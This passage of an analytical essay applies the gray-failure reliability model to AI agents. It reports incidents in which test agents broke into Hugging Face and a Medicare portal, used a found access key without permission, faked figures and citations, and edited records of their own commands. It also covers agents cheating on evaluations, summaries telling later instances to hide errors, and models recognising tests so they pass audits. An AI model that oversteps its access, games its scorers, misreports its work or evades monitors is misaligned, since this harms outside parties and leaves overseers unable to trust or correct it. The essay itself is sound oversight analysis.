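| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether its own data is affected |
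| 19 July | An alert reveals agents attacking OpenAI's own systems, and responders begin to stop the tests |
| 20 July | Stolen credentials in OpenAI's files match those taken from Hugging Face |

Hugging Face detected the intrusion within five days. OpenAI took nine days to learn that its agents had carried it out, and might have taken longer if they had not also attacked OpenAI.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits the detection of the intrusion to a system that uses language models to sort through security alerts. No single alert revealed the intrusion, but several together did. The company could tell that AI agents had carried out the attack but not which model they ran on. Its investigation had also found the address of an OpenAI server, while OpenAI had the stolen credentials, and the connection became clear only when the two companies compared their evidence.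 This resembles an intrinsic gray failure, in which no party can see the whole problem. But a better observer at OpenAI could have found the problem alone, because the agents' written reasoning described what they were doing. OpenAI's monitoring of such reasoning had focused on staff who used its models for programming, not on research runs.

The agents harmed Hugging Face, but it did not depend on them, so strictly it was not their user. If a victim counts as a user, the agents were in gray failure from the day Hugging Face noticed the harm until 19 July.

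The weeks before the attack don't fit the definition of gray failure, because the observer worked but the reactor did not. On 27 June, two weeks before the break-in, responders had identified both the message board and the test it came from. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) likewise concludes that the company missed some warnings and failed to act on others. Like the reboots of Azure's full storage server, the July rebuild made the server look healthy again but left the underlying problem in place, in this case a condition that had led the agents to search for a way out. Of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any model, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among those 198.

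OpenAI says its current monitoring would have paged its security team more than a day before the break-in. The company made this estimate with hindsight, and an earlier page would not have helped if staff had again decided to let the test run. The more important change is that staff who receive such a page must now pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This will interrupt some harmless experiments, but it removes the option staff chose on 27 June.

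### A false assumption shared by hundreds of agents

METR, which evaluates AI models, investigated the week of the attack with a researcher from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. Its report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack.

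The agents could have cheated without attacking anyone, because within hours of setting up the message board they had worked out how to produce the expected answer to any task. They did not use this method, assuming that the automatic scorer would read the record of each run and reject answers obtained by cheating. As far as METR could establish, OpenAI had never built such a check. Much of the agents' later work was an attempt to fool the check they had assumed existed, and this led to the attack on Hugging Face. METR thinks the main aim of the attack was to learn how the scorer worked.

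The message board helped spread the mistake. One agent passed the assumption to a newcomer, which then became the main coordinator and sent hundreds of assignments to others. Of 30 runs that METR picked at random, nine had received work that originated with this coordinator. False status messages spread in a similar way during the Amazon S3 outage of 2008. The message board was probably not the only cause, since the assumption came from the published description of ExploitGym, and agents running on the same model could have reached the same wrong conclusion independently. METR's data doesn't show how many did.

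The agents also tried to falsify the evidence against them. In roughly 7% of the runs METR evaluated, they succeeded in making the record show a different command from the one they ran. All the changes METR found were small, but an observer that relies on such records can no longer assume that a faulty component reports its own actions correctly.

The investigation has limits. METR's staff and the Redwood researcher spent six days at OpenAI, and there was so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. Their data lacked a small part of the communication of the agents under investigation. OpenAI could remove confidential details, though METR states that it marked any resulting gap that was important to its conclusions.

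### Twelve weeks before Australia knew

On 19 June 2026, Australian time, another OpenAI agent broke into a portal that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. OpenAI had given it the task of researching medical spending as part of an internal test. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs what followed from emails that the government released on 23 November:

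| Step | Date | Time since the previous step |
|---|---|---|
| The agent enters the portal | 19 June | |
| OpenAI records the incident after reviewing old runs | By 12 August | 54 days |
| OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency in charge | 10 September | 29 days |
| The agency's staff read the email | 11 September | A day and a half |
| They confirm the security flaw and take the portal offline | 15 September | 4 days |

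The agent retrieved files that were not public, but OpenAI found no evidence that it had read patients' records. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that OpenAI attributed the delay between discovery and notification to "validating and investigating the facts". OpenAI sent its message to an inbox for public reports of security problems, which the agency checked once a day. According to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026), the government's inquiry will also examine why its own systems missed the breach.

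For the first 54 days, neither OpenAI nor the agency recorded anything wrong. The 2017 definition does not count this as a gray failure, because a fault that neither side observes falls in the same row of the table as a healthy system. For the next 29 days, the situation was the reverse of a gray failure, because OpenAI, the operator, knew about the fault and the affected agency did not. OpenAI could stop its agent, but only the agency could repair the portal.

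Anthropic has had such cases too. On 30 July, it disclosed that its models had broken into three outside organisations during tests that dated back to April.

### Most known cases had no complaining user

In September 2026, OpenAI published reports on six more incidents. Mediafax's *OpenAI dezvăluie șase noi incidente de siguranță AI* gives dates for two of them, which the table compares with the two break-ins.

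| Conduct | Began | First noticed by | Days until OpenAI knew | Gray failure? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Break-in at Hugging Face | 11 July | Hugging Face | 9 | Yes, if a victim counts as a user |
| Break-in at the Medicare portal | 19 June | OpenAI | 54 | No, the agency did not notice |
| Invented earnings figures | 15 May | OpenAI | 10 | No, OpenAI reports no complaint |
| Notes telling the model to ignore its developers' instructions | 18 July | OpenAI | 22 | No, OpenAI reports no complaint |

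Only the first case comes close to the definition. In the other three, the operator found the problem itself, although late.

This pattern is little guide to undetected misbehaviour, because a case becomes public if a victim notices it, as Hugging Face did, or if the operator searches its records and reports what it finds. OpenAI found the Medicare break-in by searching billions of past runs. A company that has not searched has nothing to report, so its agents may look better behaved. OpenAI itself warned that the six cases it disclosed do not measure how often its models misbehave, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Discloses Six New AI Safety Incidents, Rolls Out Formal Reporting Framework*.

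In October, OpenAI reported four more incidents, which involved financial, medical and government data (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*). OpenAI rated two of them as critical but did not discover or disclose them until months after they happened. Nobody can tell from such reports how many cases remain unknown.

### False reports of success

IT-Online's *OpenAI discloses new agent issues, sets up reporting framework* (2026) describes an agent that falsely claimed to have finished its work. The agent could not retrieve the data for a routine question about earnings in a Californian county, even after using an access key that it had found online and had no permission to use. It then made up the figures and presented them as coming from the requested source. A health check would have passed this answer, and a user could have discovered the error only by looking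 up the figures.

In another case, a user asked an agent for a list of large lakes with a citation from a web page. The list was correct, but the agent had calculated it itself and then uploaded its own file to the public internet so that it would have a page to cite. A test that checked only the list would have counted this run as a success.

Errors can also pass from one stage of a task to the next. A model can handle only a limited amount of text at once, so during a long task it writes a summary, and a new instance continues from there. During the training of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the Hugging Face attack, some summaries contained instructions to hide mistakes from the user. In one example from Mediafax, an agent that could not find some historical data proposed inventing plausible values and telling the user only if asked. The next instance starts with the summary instead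 of the full record, so it may have nothing to check the summary against.

OpenAI found such instructions in 2.15% of the summaries it monitored while training GPT-5.6 Sol, and in 0.27% for its successor, GPT-6 Astra. If a task needs ten summaries and each is affected independently, the chance that at least one is affected is

1 − (1 − 0.0215)<sup>10</sup> ≈ 20%

for GPT-5.6 Sol and about 3% for Astra. The true share of affected tasks is probably lower, because concealment is likely to be concentrated in tasks where something has already gone wrong. Those are also the tasks where the user most needs an honest report. The percentages come from training, and OpenAI has not published a rate for customers' work.

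### One set of runs, three scores

METR (2026) ran into the same difficulty when it tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's ability. Its measure, the time horizon, is the length of task that a model completes half the time, judged by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR detected more cheating by this model than by any other public model it had tested in the same way. In one task, for example, the model extracted hidden code that contained the expected answer. The result depended on how METR treated these runs:

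| Treatment of runs with cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range METR can measure reliably |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, although the model's behaviour is the same in all three rows. An automatic scorer that checks only the final result would tend towards the last row, while someone who reads the runs carefully would arrive at the first. Excluding the runs in which the model cheated does not solve the problem, because it removes all the data for several of the long tasks that most affect the estimate. METR considers none of the three numbers robust. Even the lowest could be too high, because any cheating that METR missed counts as success.

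METR noticed the cheating, so this was not a gray failure in its case, but it would have been for a company that watched only the automatic scores while its customers received work that did not do what they asked.

METR took some comfort from how openly the model misbehaved. It argued that if OpenAI could detect and report cheating and concealment, the company would probably detect more dangerous tendencies too. Two events weaken this argument. Agents took control of OpenAI's shared server on 26 June, the day METR published its assessment, and the break-in at Hugging Face came about two weeks later.

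METR also warned that a sharp fall in visible misbehaviour could be a bad sign, because a later model might have learned to avoid detection. It had seen GPT-5.6 Sol reason about the test environment, and OpenAI had told it of attempts to have another instance hide evidence. The drop in concealing summaries from 2.15% to 0.27% could therefore mean that Astra writes fewer such instructions, or that it writes them in ways OpenAI's monitor does not recognise. METR says that ruling out the second possibility requires deep access to a company's internal systems, which outside evaluators do not get in ordinary pre-release tests.

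## How well does gray failure describe misbehaving AI components?

Several papers from 2026 apply gray failure to AI agents, though not all of them define it in terms of observers. *MeshHeal* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026) studies networks of agents that hand work to one another without a central controller. It defines an agent as being in gray failure if the agent still replies to its neighbours in the right format but has become worse than normal at some tasks. The decline has to last, since even a healthy language model sometimes gives a wrong answer. Like "fail-slow", this definition describes the component's condition, regardless of who notices it.

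*When Errors Become Narratives* stays closer to the 2017 model. Its author runs a personal assistant made of about 40 scheduled jobs and describes 22 incidents in which something was wrong while every automatic check passed. In four of them, the system turned an internal error into a fluent false report, a kind of failure the author calls "fail-plausible". The author considers this worse than ordinary gray failure because the reader receives a false signal instead of no signal.

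Other papers borrow parts of the idea. *SuperLocalMemory 4.0* (2026) uses differential observability to describe a learning program whose activity counters rise while the values it has learned never change. *Towards an Agent Operating System* (2026) points out that classical failure detectors are designed for components that fail by crashing and are either healthy or not, and that neither assumption holds for agents.

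### The parts, and one the 2017 model lacks

| Role | In a cloud service | With an AI component |
|---|---|---|
| Observer | Heartbeats and probes | Uptime checks, tests before release, filters on outputs, monitors that read an agent's reasoning |
| Reactor | A program that restarts or replaces parts | A filter that blocks an answer, or staff who restore an older version or stop a run |
| User | A customer's program or another service | The person or program that asked for the work |
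| Outsider | No role | Anyone else the agent's actions affect, such as the owner of a website it uses |

The 2017 model doesn't account for people who don't depend on the system, so this row extends the model and is not a published result. A slow disk harms only those who depend on it, directly or through other programs, but an agent acting for one person can harm someone who never asked it for anything, even if the requester is happy with the result. The strict definition counts such a system as healthy because neither the observer nor any user sees a fault.

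The definition would cover such cases if "user" meant anyone the component affects. Ordinary software needs this small change too, because a hijacked mail server can serve its owner perfectly while sending spam to strangers. Under the wider definition, somebody still has evidence of the fault while the party able to stop it does not, which is the feature that matters in practice. The definition still leaves out the Medicare break-in of 2026, which nobody noticed for weeks.

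### Where the comparison holds

Operators of AI components, like cloud operators, judge health by a proxy. An agent that plans a task badly can still return HTTP status 200, the web's success code. The assistant in *When Errors Become Narratives* had 4,286 unit tests and 827 further checks. At one point, 67 of those checks had been running empty instructions for months and reporting a pass.

Layers between the parties also hide faults, and a language model can make this worse. One of the four fabrications developed as follows:

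1. A malformed character in text from the web cut short a request to a model, and the reply was an error message with the code 400.
2. A logging function wrote the error message to the channel that carried results, so the stored results filled up with error text.
3. Another model, whose task was to find themes in these results, wrote a confident analysis of a "Hugging Face platform crisis".
4. The system sent this to the user as a routine digest.

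No such crisis had happened. The most important repair was a single operator that sent log messages to a separate channel. In another incident, a digest failed on two consecutive days with the message "HTTP 502: Bad Gateway". The backup model's free quota had run out. The original error included this cause, but three layers of software each shortened the message until the cause was gone.

Responsibility for a bad answer is easy to dispute because the answer depends on the model, the servers that run it, the program around it, its tools and the user's instructions. Chen and colleagues list serving problems, corrupted or overflowing context, stale memory, broken tools and changes to the underlying model as possible causes of a decline. All of these look like worse answers to the user. The owner of each part may find that part healthy, as the teams at Azure did when virtual machines lost their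 disks.

### One fault in ten thousand calls

Scale turns rare faults into daily ones. Suppose that a model does something harmful in one call out of 10,000, and that staff audit 1,000 calls picked at random and recognise every fault they see. The chance that they find nothing is

(1 − 1/10,000)<sup>1,000</sup> ≈ 90%.

At 10 million calls a day, the same fault occurs about 1,000 times a day. The table extends the calculation to larger audits. Its last two columns give the highest fault rate at which an audit would still have a one-in-twenty chance of finding no faults, and the number of faults a day at that rate.

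| Calls audited | Chance of missing a 1-in-10,000 fault | Highest rate a clean audit leaves plausible | Faults a day at 10 million calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 90% | 1 in 330 | 30,000 |
| 10,000 | 37% | 1 in 3,300 | 3,000 |
| 30,000 | 5% | 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 |
| 100,000 | Less than 0.01% | 1 in 33,000 | 300 |

Reading 30,000 calls at one minute each would take 500 hours. If the readers recognise only half of the faults, they need to read twice as many calls. Users are not much help in finding faults this thinly spread, because each affected person sees one bad answer and has no reason to think it is part of a pattern. Operators therefore have a strong incentive to have other models read the calls, but this works only to the extent that those models catch the first model's mistakes.

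### When neither side sees a fault

The comparison with gray failure starts to fail where nobody has specified correct behaviour, as with a chatbot that gives advice on a family quarrel. Chen and colleagues avoid the problem by comparing an agent with its own normal ability. They knew that ability in their experiments because they created the failures themselves, by replacing a strong model with a weak one, and used benchmark questions with known answers. Operators in production usually have neither a known baseline nor known answers.

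The user may also be satisfied with a bad answer. As long as the reader of the digest believed in the platform crisis, neither the observer nor the user detected a problem, so it was not yet a gray failure by the 2017 definition. Calling fail-plausible failure an escalation of gray failure is therefore only partly right, because it begins in the same row of the table as a healthy system and becomes gray only when the reader grows suspicious. That can take a long time. In one case, a weekly review job whose model call had failed sent out leftover headings as findings and recorded a success, and casual readers didn't notice for weeks.

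According to the same paper, a person reading the output found about 70% of the silent failures. That share comes from one system whose operator classified the incidents with an AI assistant's help, and the sample excludes anything the tests had caught. It still suggests that detection depends heavily on readers who doubt the output. Many people who used the 2025 GPT-4o update did not doubt its output because they liked the flattery.

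### Models that make the same mistakes

Replication protects against independent faults, but copies of one model have the same flaws. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) cites experiments in which agents running on the same model often failed together, so an engineer cannot multiply their individual reliabilities to get their combined reliability.

Using different models helps less than one would expect. Kim, Garg and colleagues (*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, while random choice among the three wrong options would give 33%. On a second set, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, while random choice would give 13%. The more accurate two models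 were, the more their errors agreed, even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

Later work measured what this does to panels of models that vote on whether an answer is good. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, used a formula from survey statistics. If k judges have an average correlation ρ between their errors, where 0 means independent and 1 means always together, the panel is worth

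k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

independent votes. Nine models from seven families had a correlation of 0.39 on one task, so the panel was worth about 2.2 votes. However many judges with that correlation an operator adds, the panel can never be worth more than 1/0.39, or about 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were right 91% of the time. Nine independent judges of the same ability would almost never agree on a wrong answer.

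| Panel | Single models | Majority vote | Effective votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine models, judging whether one sentence follows from another (Kohli) | Best 71.8% | 72.0% | 2.2 |
| The same nine, on a second set of sentences (Kohli) | Best 84.2% | 77.7% | 2.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, picking the better of two answers | 91% to 93% each | 93.3% | 1.4 |
| Fifteen models, on Colombian law | Best 90.5% | 84.3% | Not given |

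The third row comes from Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*. If three judges were each right 92% of the time and erred independently, their majority would be right about 98% of the time. The majority of the three models was right 93.3% of the time, and all three made the same error 7.7 times as often as they would if their errors were independent. Judges from different companies were about as correlated (0.42) as three models from Google (0.40). Hossain and colleagues caution that the number of effective votes measures lost information and does not predict how accurate the majority will be.

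The fourth row is from *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026). On 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the fifteen models had the right answer, but the majority often outvoted it. Models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time, on average.

*The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) treats a model's errors as crash faults because they are not malicious, and concludes that 2f + 1 agents can tolerate f errors by majority vote. That is enough agents if a trusted program collects every answer and at most f are wrong. But errors that agents share break the second condition on the questions where the vote is needed.

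### Why a restart is a weak remedy

Restarting an agent clears its current conversation, which helps if the fault is there. In one of the assistant's incidents, the system had stored an alert in the chat history, and 36 minutes later the model answered an unrelated question with invented repair instructions. A fresh conversation would have removed the alert. But a restart doesn't change the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, or anything the agent has written to disk.

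In another incident on the same system, the agent wrote "task complete" notes into HEARTBEAT.md, a file that the surrounding software reserved for its heartbeat routine. Because the file was no longer empty, the software prompted the model to answer with a short acknowledgement if nothing needed attention. Another layer removed that acknowledgement from outgoing messages, so the user received no replies for 13 hours even though every part worked as designed. Restarting the model would not have cleared the file.

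When the flaw is in a model's weights, the equivalent of replacing a faulty disk is to go back to an earlier version or retrain the model. Switching to a spare copy doesn't help, because it has the same flaw.

### A component that can recognise a test

Unlike a slow disk, which is as slow in a test as in service, a language model can behave differently when it is tested, because its input often contains clues to whether it is being tested. Researchers call a model's recognition that it is being tested "evaluation awareness". The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), by the UK's AI Security Institute, distinguishes unprompted awareness, which is how often a model mentions a test in its reasoning or answers, from prompted awareness, which is how well it can tell tests from real use when asked.

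*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well models recognize tests when asked. It gave 12 models 746 records of conversations and agent sessions, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked whether each was a test. The models' AUC ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, where 0.5 is chance, and the newest model in each company's family scored highest. Every model found conversations more like real use when a Claude model had written the answers, and the identity of the answering model explained 11% of the variation. Li and colleagues treat the result as an upper limit on what a model would notice unasked. It doesn't show whether a model would act on what it noticed.

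Reported rates of unprompted evaluation awareness vary widely. In a talk summarised in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025), the head of the testing organisation Apollo Research gave a rise from 1–2% to 20.6%. The summary assigns the first figure to Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 and the second to experimental models trained with reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. OpenAI and Apollo had studied such models together. Taken literally, the summary compares two companies' models, but the figures could also describe a single OpenAI training run. The low starting figure is doubtful for Sonnet 3.7, since Apollo had found it reasoning about tests in up to a third of the runs in one study.

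Other evidence does show awareness growing within a training run. Li and colleagues cite Anthropic's figures showing that Claude Sonnet 4.5's voiced awareness rose from 20% to 80% over training. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) found that reasoning about how a task would be graded increased across successive versions in OpenAI's o3 line. According to OpenAI, by the end of one such phase of training this reasoning was so elaborate that researchers struggled to tell whether the model believed it was in a test.

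A lower rate of voiced test awareness isn't necessarily reassuring. The trade publication Forkast reports that Apollo found GPT-5.6 Sol voicing awareness of being tested in 16% of samples, against 43% for a version of GPT-5.5. The newer model may notice tests less often or may mention them less. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) found a pattern of internal activity that separates test prompts from real ones in each of the six openly available models they examined. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's answers to test prompts didn't mention a test, and the internal pattern hardly predicted which answers would. The test prompts and real conversations also differed in subject and style, which may partly explain the pattern.

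Several experiments suggest that a model's awareness of being tested changes how it behaves. According to the summary of Hobbhahn's talk, suppressing this awareness increased covert harmful behaviour, and adding awareness reduced it. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) cites a similar result from Anthropic, in which Sonnet 4.5 became more likely to misbehave in some staged temptations after researchers suppressed its voiced awareness. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) state in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* that awareness has already influenced the results of alignment tests. Heidari and colleagues report that one outside evaluator declined to give a verdict on a frontier model because the model mentioned being tested too often for the tests to be reliable.

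An audit of 30,000 calls has a 5% chance of missing a 1-in-10,000 fault if the model behaves the same in the audit as in normal use. If the model identifies 90% of the prompts as tests and behaves well on those, the chance of missing the fault rises to 74%. If it identifies all of them, an audit of any size will miss the fault. An audit can also overstate the fault rate, since a model may behave worse in a test because it infers that its actions have no real consequences.

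Gray's Heisenbugs also depend on the observer, but the observer disturbs the fault by accident. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) similarly distinguishes between an AI model that is merely fragile to the quirks of tests and one that uses those quirks to pursue different aims in different settings. Both can produce the same test results, so more tests of the same kind cannot tell them apart.

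### Gray or Byzantine?

The best argument for treating misbehaving AI components as gray failures is that most recorded AI faults can be explained without intent. Examples include the routing errors at Anthropic, the weak predictions of the sepsis model and the four fabrications in the personal assistant. In the fabrications, the system had passed error messages, stale alerts or unlabelled notes to the model, or had itself produced text that resembled a finding.

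Deliberate concealment, as when agents in the July 2026 incident altered the record of their own commands, is closer to a Byzantine fault than to a gray failure. *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents* (2025) notes that most multi-agent frameworks allow only for unintentional errors. *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (2026) applies the term "Byzantine" both to agents that follow the rules but answer wrongly and to agents that break the rules, because other agents cannot tell them apart. This broad definition is convenient for operators, who can respond to a false answer without first determining its cause.

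The guarantees of Byzantine fault tolerance are harder to apply to AI models than the term "Byzantine" is. *A Byzantine Fault Tolerance Approach towards AI Safety* (2025) recommends consensus among models that differ in design, hardware and training data and ideally come from different vendors. But such a protocol works only while no more than f of its 3f + 1 replicas are faulty, so a panel of four models can tolerate one faulty model. If four models are each wrong on 8% of questions and err independently, at least two are wrong on 3.4% of questions. If they always err together, the limit is exceeded on 8%. The correlations that Hossain and colleagues measured between vendors' models put real panels somewhere between these two cases.

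*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) adds that the classical protocols assume deterministic behaviour that others can verify, but two healthy models may answer the same question in different words. A protocol that compares replies exactly would treat one of them as faulty.

In pilot tests, *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* (2025) found that groups of language model agents solving school mathematics problems could reach consensus even when six of seven members were malicious, far beyond the classical limit of one third. This doesn't contradict the proof by Lamport, Shostak and Pease, because a lieutenant in their proof can check an order only by asking others, while an agent can solve the problem itself and ignore the majority. The result should carry over to other tasks where each agent can check an answer by itself, but those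 tasks need voting least.

### Is any AI behaviour metastable?

Farahbakhsh and colleagues define metastable failure as bad behaviour that sustains itself after a temporary shock. The definition does not require overload, so it could in principle apply to what agents say and do. Showing that it does would require identifying the shock, showing that it had ended, and finding the loop that kept the behaviour going.

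*When Agents Do Not Stop* (2026) reports 74 potential endless loops in a search of 6,549 agent projects. In one, a planner calls a model repeatedly until it returns a plan in the right format, with no limit on the number of attempts. If the model can never produce that format, the loop is an ordinary bug, because its cause is still present. The loop could become part of a metastable failure if the repeated calls slowed the model's servers and the slowness caused more failed replies. That would be a retry storm, which can happen with any kind of server.

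*Dynamic Governance of Multi-LLM Agent Systems for Collaborative Conversational Outcomes* (2026) comes closer. In its simulated conversations, one agent sometimes drifted into agreeing with everything, and at other times both sides stayed polite but settled nothing. The paper describes these as stable but poor states that a separate controller has to correct. A sustaining loop seems to keep the system in these states, but they appeared while the developers were still training it, with no identified shock. *First-Order Recoverability Collapse in Self-Referential Information Decoders* (2026) applies metastable failure to an AI system's operating loop, but as a theoretical model.

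The OpenAI agents kept searching for a way out after engineers had rebuilt their server, but this does not meet the definition of a metastable failure, because the tests still contained the unsolved tasks that had triggered the search. None of these cases establishes a metastable failure in an AI model's behaviour, as opposed to in the servers that run it.

### Which remedies carry over

Panorama's principle, that the parties making requests should report on the component that answers them, carries over best to groups of agents. Chen and colleagues built a version of it:

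1. A neighbouring agent with the same speciality scores each piece of work three times, and the median counts.
2. If the score is low or the three scores differ widely, two reviewers assess the work separately, exchange explanations and score it again.
3. If the score is still low, the reviewers write a correction.
4. An agent whose scores stay below its peers' over many tasks first has all its work reviewed by two agents, and later receives no ordinary work.
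5. Occasional trial tasks allow an excluded agent to return once it has recovered.

With some agents degraded, the network answered 83.9% of benchmark questions correctly, compared with 80.7% for the best alternative, and used less than half as much computation. The method needs healthy peers for comparison, so it would miss an update that made every copy worse. It also needs reviewers who can recognise bad work. When the requesters are human, a report that the code did not run or that a figure does not match its source is better evidence than a thumbs-up. As with Panorama, an operator has to decide how far to trust the reports.

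Reports from affected outsiders matter most when an agent acts beyond the conversation, because the person who made the request may have nothing to complain about. These reports work only if the outsider can find out whose agent it was and reach someone who can stop it. Hugging Face could detect the attack on it in July 2026 but could not identify the model. The operator also needs reliable records to check a report against, and an agent that can edit its own log makes those records unreliable. *Towards an Agent Operating System* therefore proposes audit records that agents cannot change.

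Combining signals is worthwhile if they fail for different reasons. Hossain and colleagues added five weaker, openly available models to a panel of six frontier models, which raised it from 1.9 effective votes to 3.8 because the two groups shared few errors. However, the larger panel's majority was right 91.5% of the time, slightly less often than the three-model panel in the table, so more independent evidence does not by itself make a simple majority vote more accurate.

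Another option is to use signals that don't come from a model. Wu (2026), in *Mechanizing the User's Eye*, tried to automate the sceptical reader who had found most of the assistant's silent failures. Five fixed rules search each message for signs such as error codes inside an article. A language model judges the text only if a rule fires, and the program discards the model's finding unless the model quotes its evidence word for word. Wu added this requirement after an earlier version of the observer reported a fault that didn't exist.

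The observer caught all six known faults in its test set and raised no false alarms on four texts without faults, but it caught none of four new kinds of fault. Of 24 past incidents, 16 left no evidence in the messages it reads, for example because a job never ran. In its first 12 days of being able to raise alarms, it raised none, which Wu does not count as evidence for or against its accuracy. During development, the observer itself failed silently ten times, including a period when its connection to the alarm system did nothing. Wu built and evaluated it on a single system, with the help of an AI assistant. The results suggest that such an observer can take over checking for faults people have already seen, while a person keeps looking for new ones and ordinary checks confirm that each job ran.
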